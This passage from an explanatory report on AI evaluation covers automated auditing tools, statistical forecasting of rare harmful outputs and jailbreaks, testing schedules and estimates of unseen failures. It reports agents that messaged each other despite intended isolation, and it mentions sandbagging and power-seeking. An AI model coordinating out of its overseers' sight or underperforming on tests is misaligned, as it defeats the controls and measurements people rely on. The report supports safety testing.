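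Later systems develop the approach. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model break a field into separate capabilities, then uses active learning, choosing each test for how much it is likely to add to the earlier results. This saves money, but someone has to choose the field. The scientist in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) has a broader assignment. It is asked for task families that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures, and is given earlier families so that it can propose different ones.

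Other automated tools mainly look for bad behaviour, so they measure propensity more than capability. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model audits another in invented scenarios, and a third judges the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios as starting points. *Audit tools of the trade*, an October 2026 paper, warns that the behaviour such an auditor draws out can depend on the context researchers give it, so an audit may find nothing because of how the auditor was briefed. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures how often a model does something a researcher has already named. This makes the tool more precise, but it doesn't help find unlisted behaviour.

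### Forecasting what a small sample misses

Testers can also miss a skill or habit because it is rare. They may try a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts.

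The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, often by sampling many answers to the same query. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. It follows a power law:

−log(p_max) = A × n^(−k)

Here n is the number of queries, p_max is the probability for the riskiest one, and A and k are constants fitted to the sample. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding skill had the same form, with compute in place of n. If the riskiest of 1,000 queries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and k were 0.2, the riskiest of 100,000 would have about a 2.6% chance, and the riskiest of 10 million about 23%.

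Anthropic tested the method on requests for dangerous information, such as how to make harmful chemicals, typically extrapolating from about 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, so when the forecast was 1 in 1,000, the true risk could easily be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. On multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

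The method can work even when the worst cases are absent from the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's summary, includes trials in which no test query crossed a chosen level of risk but some later queries did. The forecasts still gave a good estimate of how often this would happen. A rival method that assumed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve fitted to the logarithms) moderately underestimated the extremes and vastly underestimated how often dangerous queries would occur. A tester who picks the wrong curve could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even with good data.

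*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to calculate the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a level of risk. If a fraction q of queries exceed it, the chance is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1 in 100,000 queries would reveal an unlisted skill, a test with 10,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including such a query. A million user queries would almost certainly include one.

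These forecasts assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did, but an attacker looking for a weakness won't. They could be useful for a skill that a model shows only occasionally, such as an attack that works once in 100,000 attempts. But researchers can only calculate the probability of a behaviour they can recognise, so they must already have named it.

### Testing during training and learning from incidents

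Frequent tests leave less time for an unnoticed skill to grow. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these figures may be out of date.

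If a training run ended with 100 times the compute of the last model tested, testing at every fourfold increase would give three tests along the way, at 4, 16 and 64 times that compute. Testing at every sixfold increase would give two. More frequent tests might still not show a skill appearing gradually, because Baherwani and colleagues saw small models acquire one between one saved copy and the next. Compute is also a poor guide to when to test in later stages of training, where a fairly short period of reinforcement learning may change a model's skills a lot, so it makes sense to test at regular time intervals as well.

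To find unlisted skills, which the same short list of tests would miss however often it was repeated, a company could rerun a large archive of machine-proposed tasks at each step and investigate the scores that moved most. Lu and colleagues did something similar with two models by giving the 1,330 GPT-4o tasks to the weaker Llama3-8B. Without having to predict where the models would differ, they found that Llama3-8B fell furthest behind on multi-step tasks and came closer on imaginative writing.

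A company's policy can also cover skills that the company doesn't yet track. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and five research categories, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). To join the tracked list, a risk had to be measurable, among other conditions. A policy that relies on thresholds needs this condition, but it leaves the skills that are hardest to measure under the weakest rules. The research categories also help only with skills that someone at OpenAI has already thought of.

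People discover some skills only when something goes wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that together they had achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

The usual tests would probably not have revealed this skill beforehand. A cyber range could have shown that each agent was good at hacking, but it scores single attempts. Zhou and colleagues' scale for modelling other minds might have given a hint, though none of their scales measures how well a thousand copies of a model can organise themselves. Testers had little reason to look for cooperation among agents they believed could not communicate.

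A test that let many copies talk to one another might have revealed it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends more open-ended testing and points to multi-agent stress tests as a way to find risks that arise only through interaction. Such a test would show what the agents could do together, but not necessarily their propensity to look for one another without being told to.

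Investigating an incident properly can reveal items to add to the list for next time. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced it. The answers would be direct evidence on premises 1 and 2. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and investigators can miss things. METR had so much material on the OpenAI case that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

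### How much a search can rule out

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimator, a classic method, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total observations

If testers watch 1,000 sessions and see 40 kinds of failure exactly once each, about 4% of further sessions should show a new kind. Many one-off failures suggest that many other kinds remain unseen. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies this kind of statistics to knowledge that a model has but has not yet shown in its answers, such as theorems it could state.

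*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure of a kind not yet seen. The researchers tried the method on records of 1,033 AI agent sessions that a language model had scored low for success, sorting the failures into 538 categories. The categories averaged fewer than two sessions each, so new kinds of failure were common. Because the researchers knew the true chance at every step, they could check the limit. It held throughout the first 3,000 steps in 97.3% of trials.

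This is an advance because it quantifies something testers have not seen, but the number applies only while new sessions resemble the old ones. It also depends on a judge that can recognise a failure, and a dangerous skill may instead be a success at something nobody asked for. If no session calls for the skill, it will not appear in the data.

The limit also applies only to how often new failures occur, not to how serious they are. If 3,000 random sessions showed no new kind of failure, a standard calculation would put the chance of one in the next session below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A service with a million sessions a day could still have up to about 1,000 such failures daily. Most might be trivial, but one could be the first sign of a skill like the agents' ability to organise themselves.
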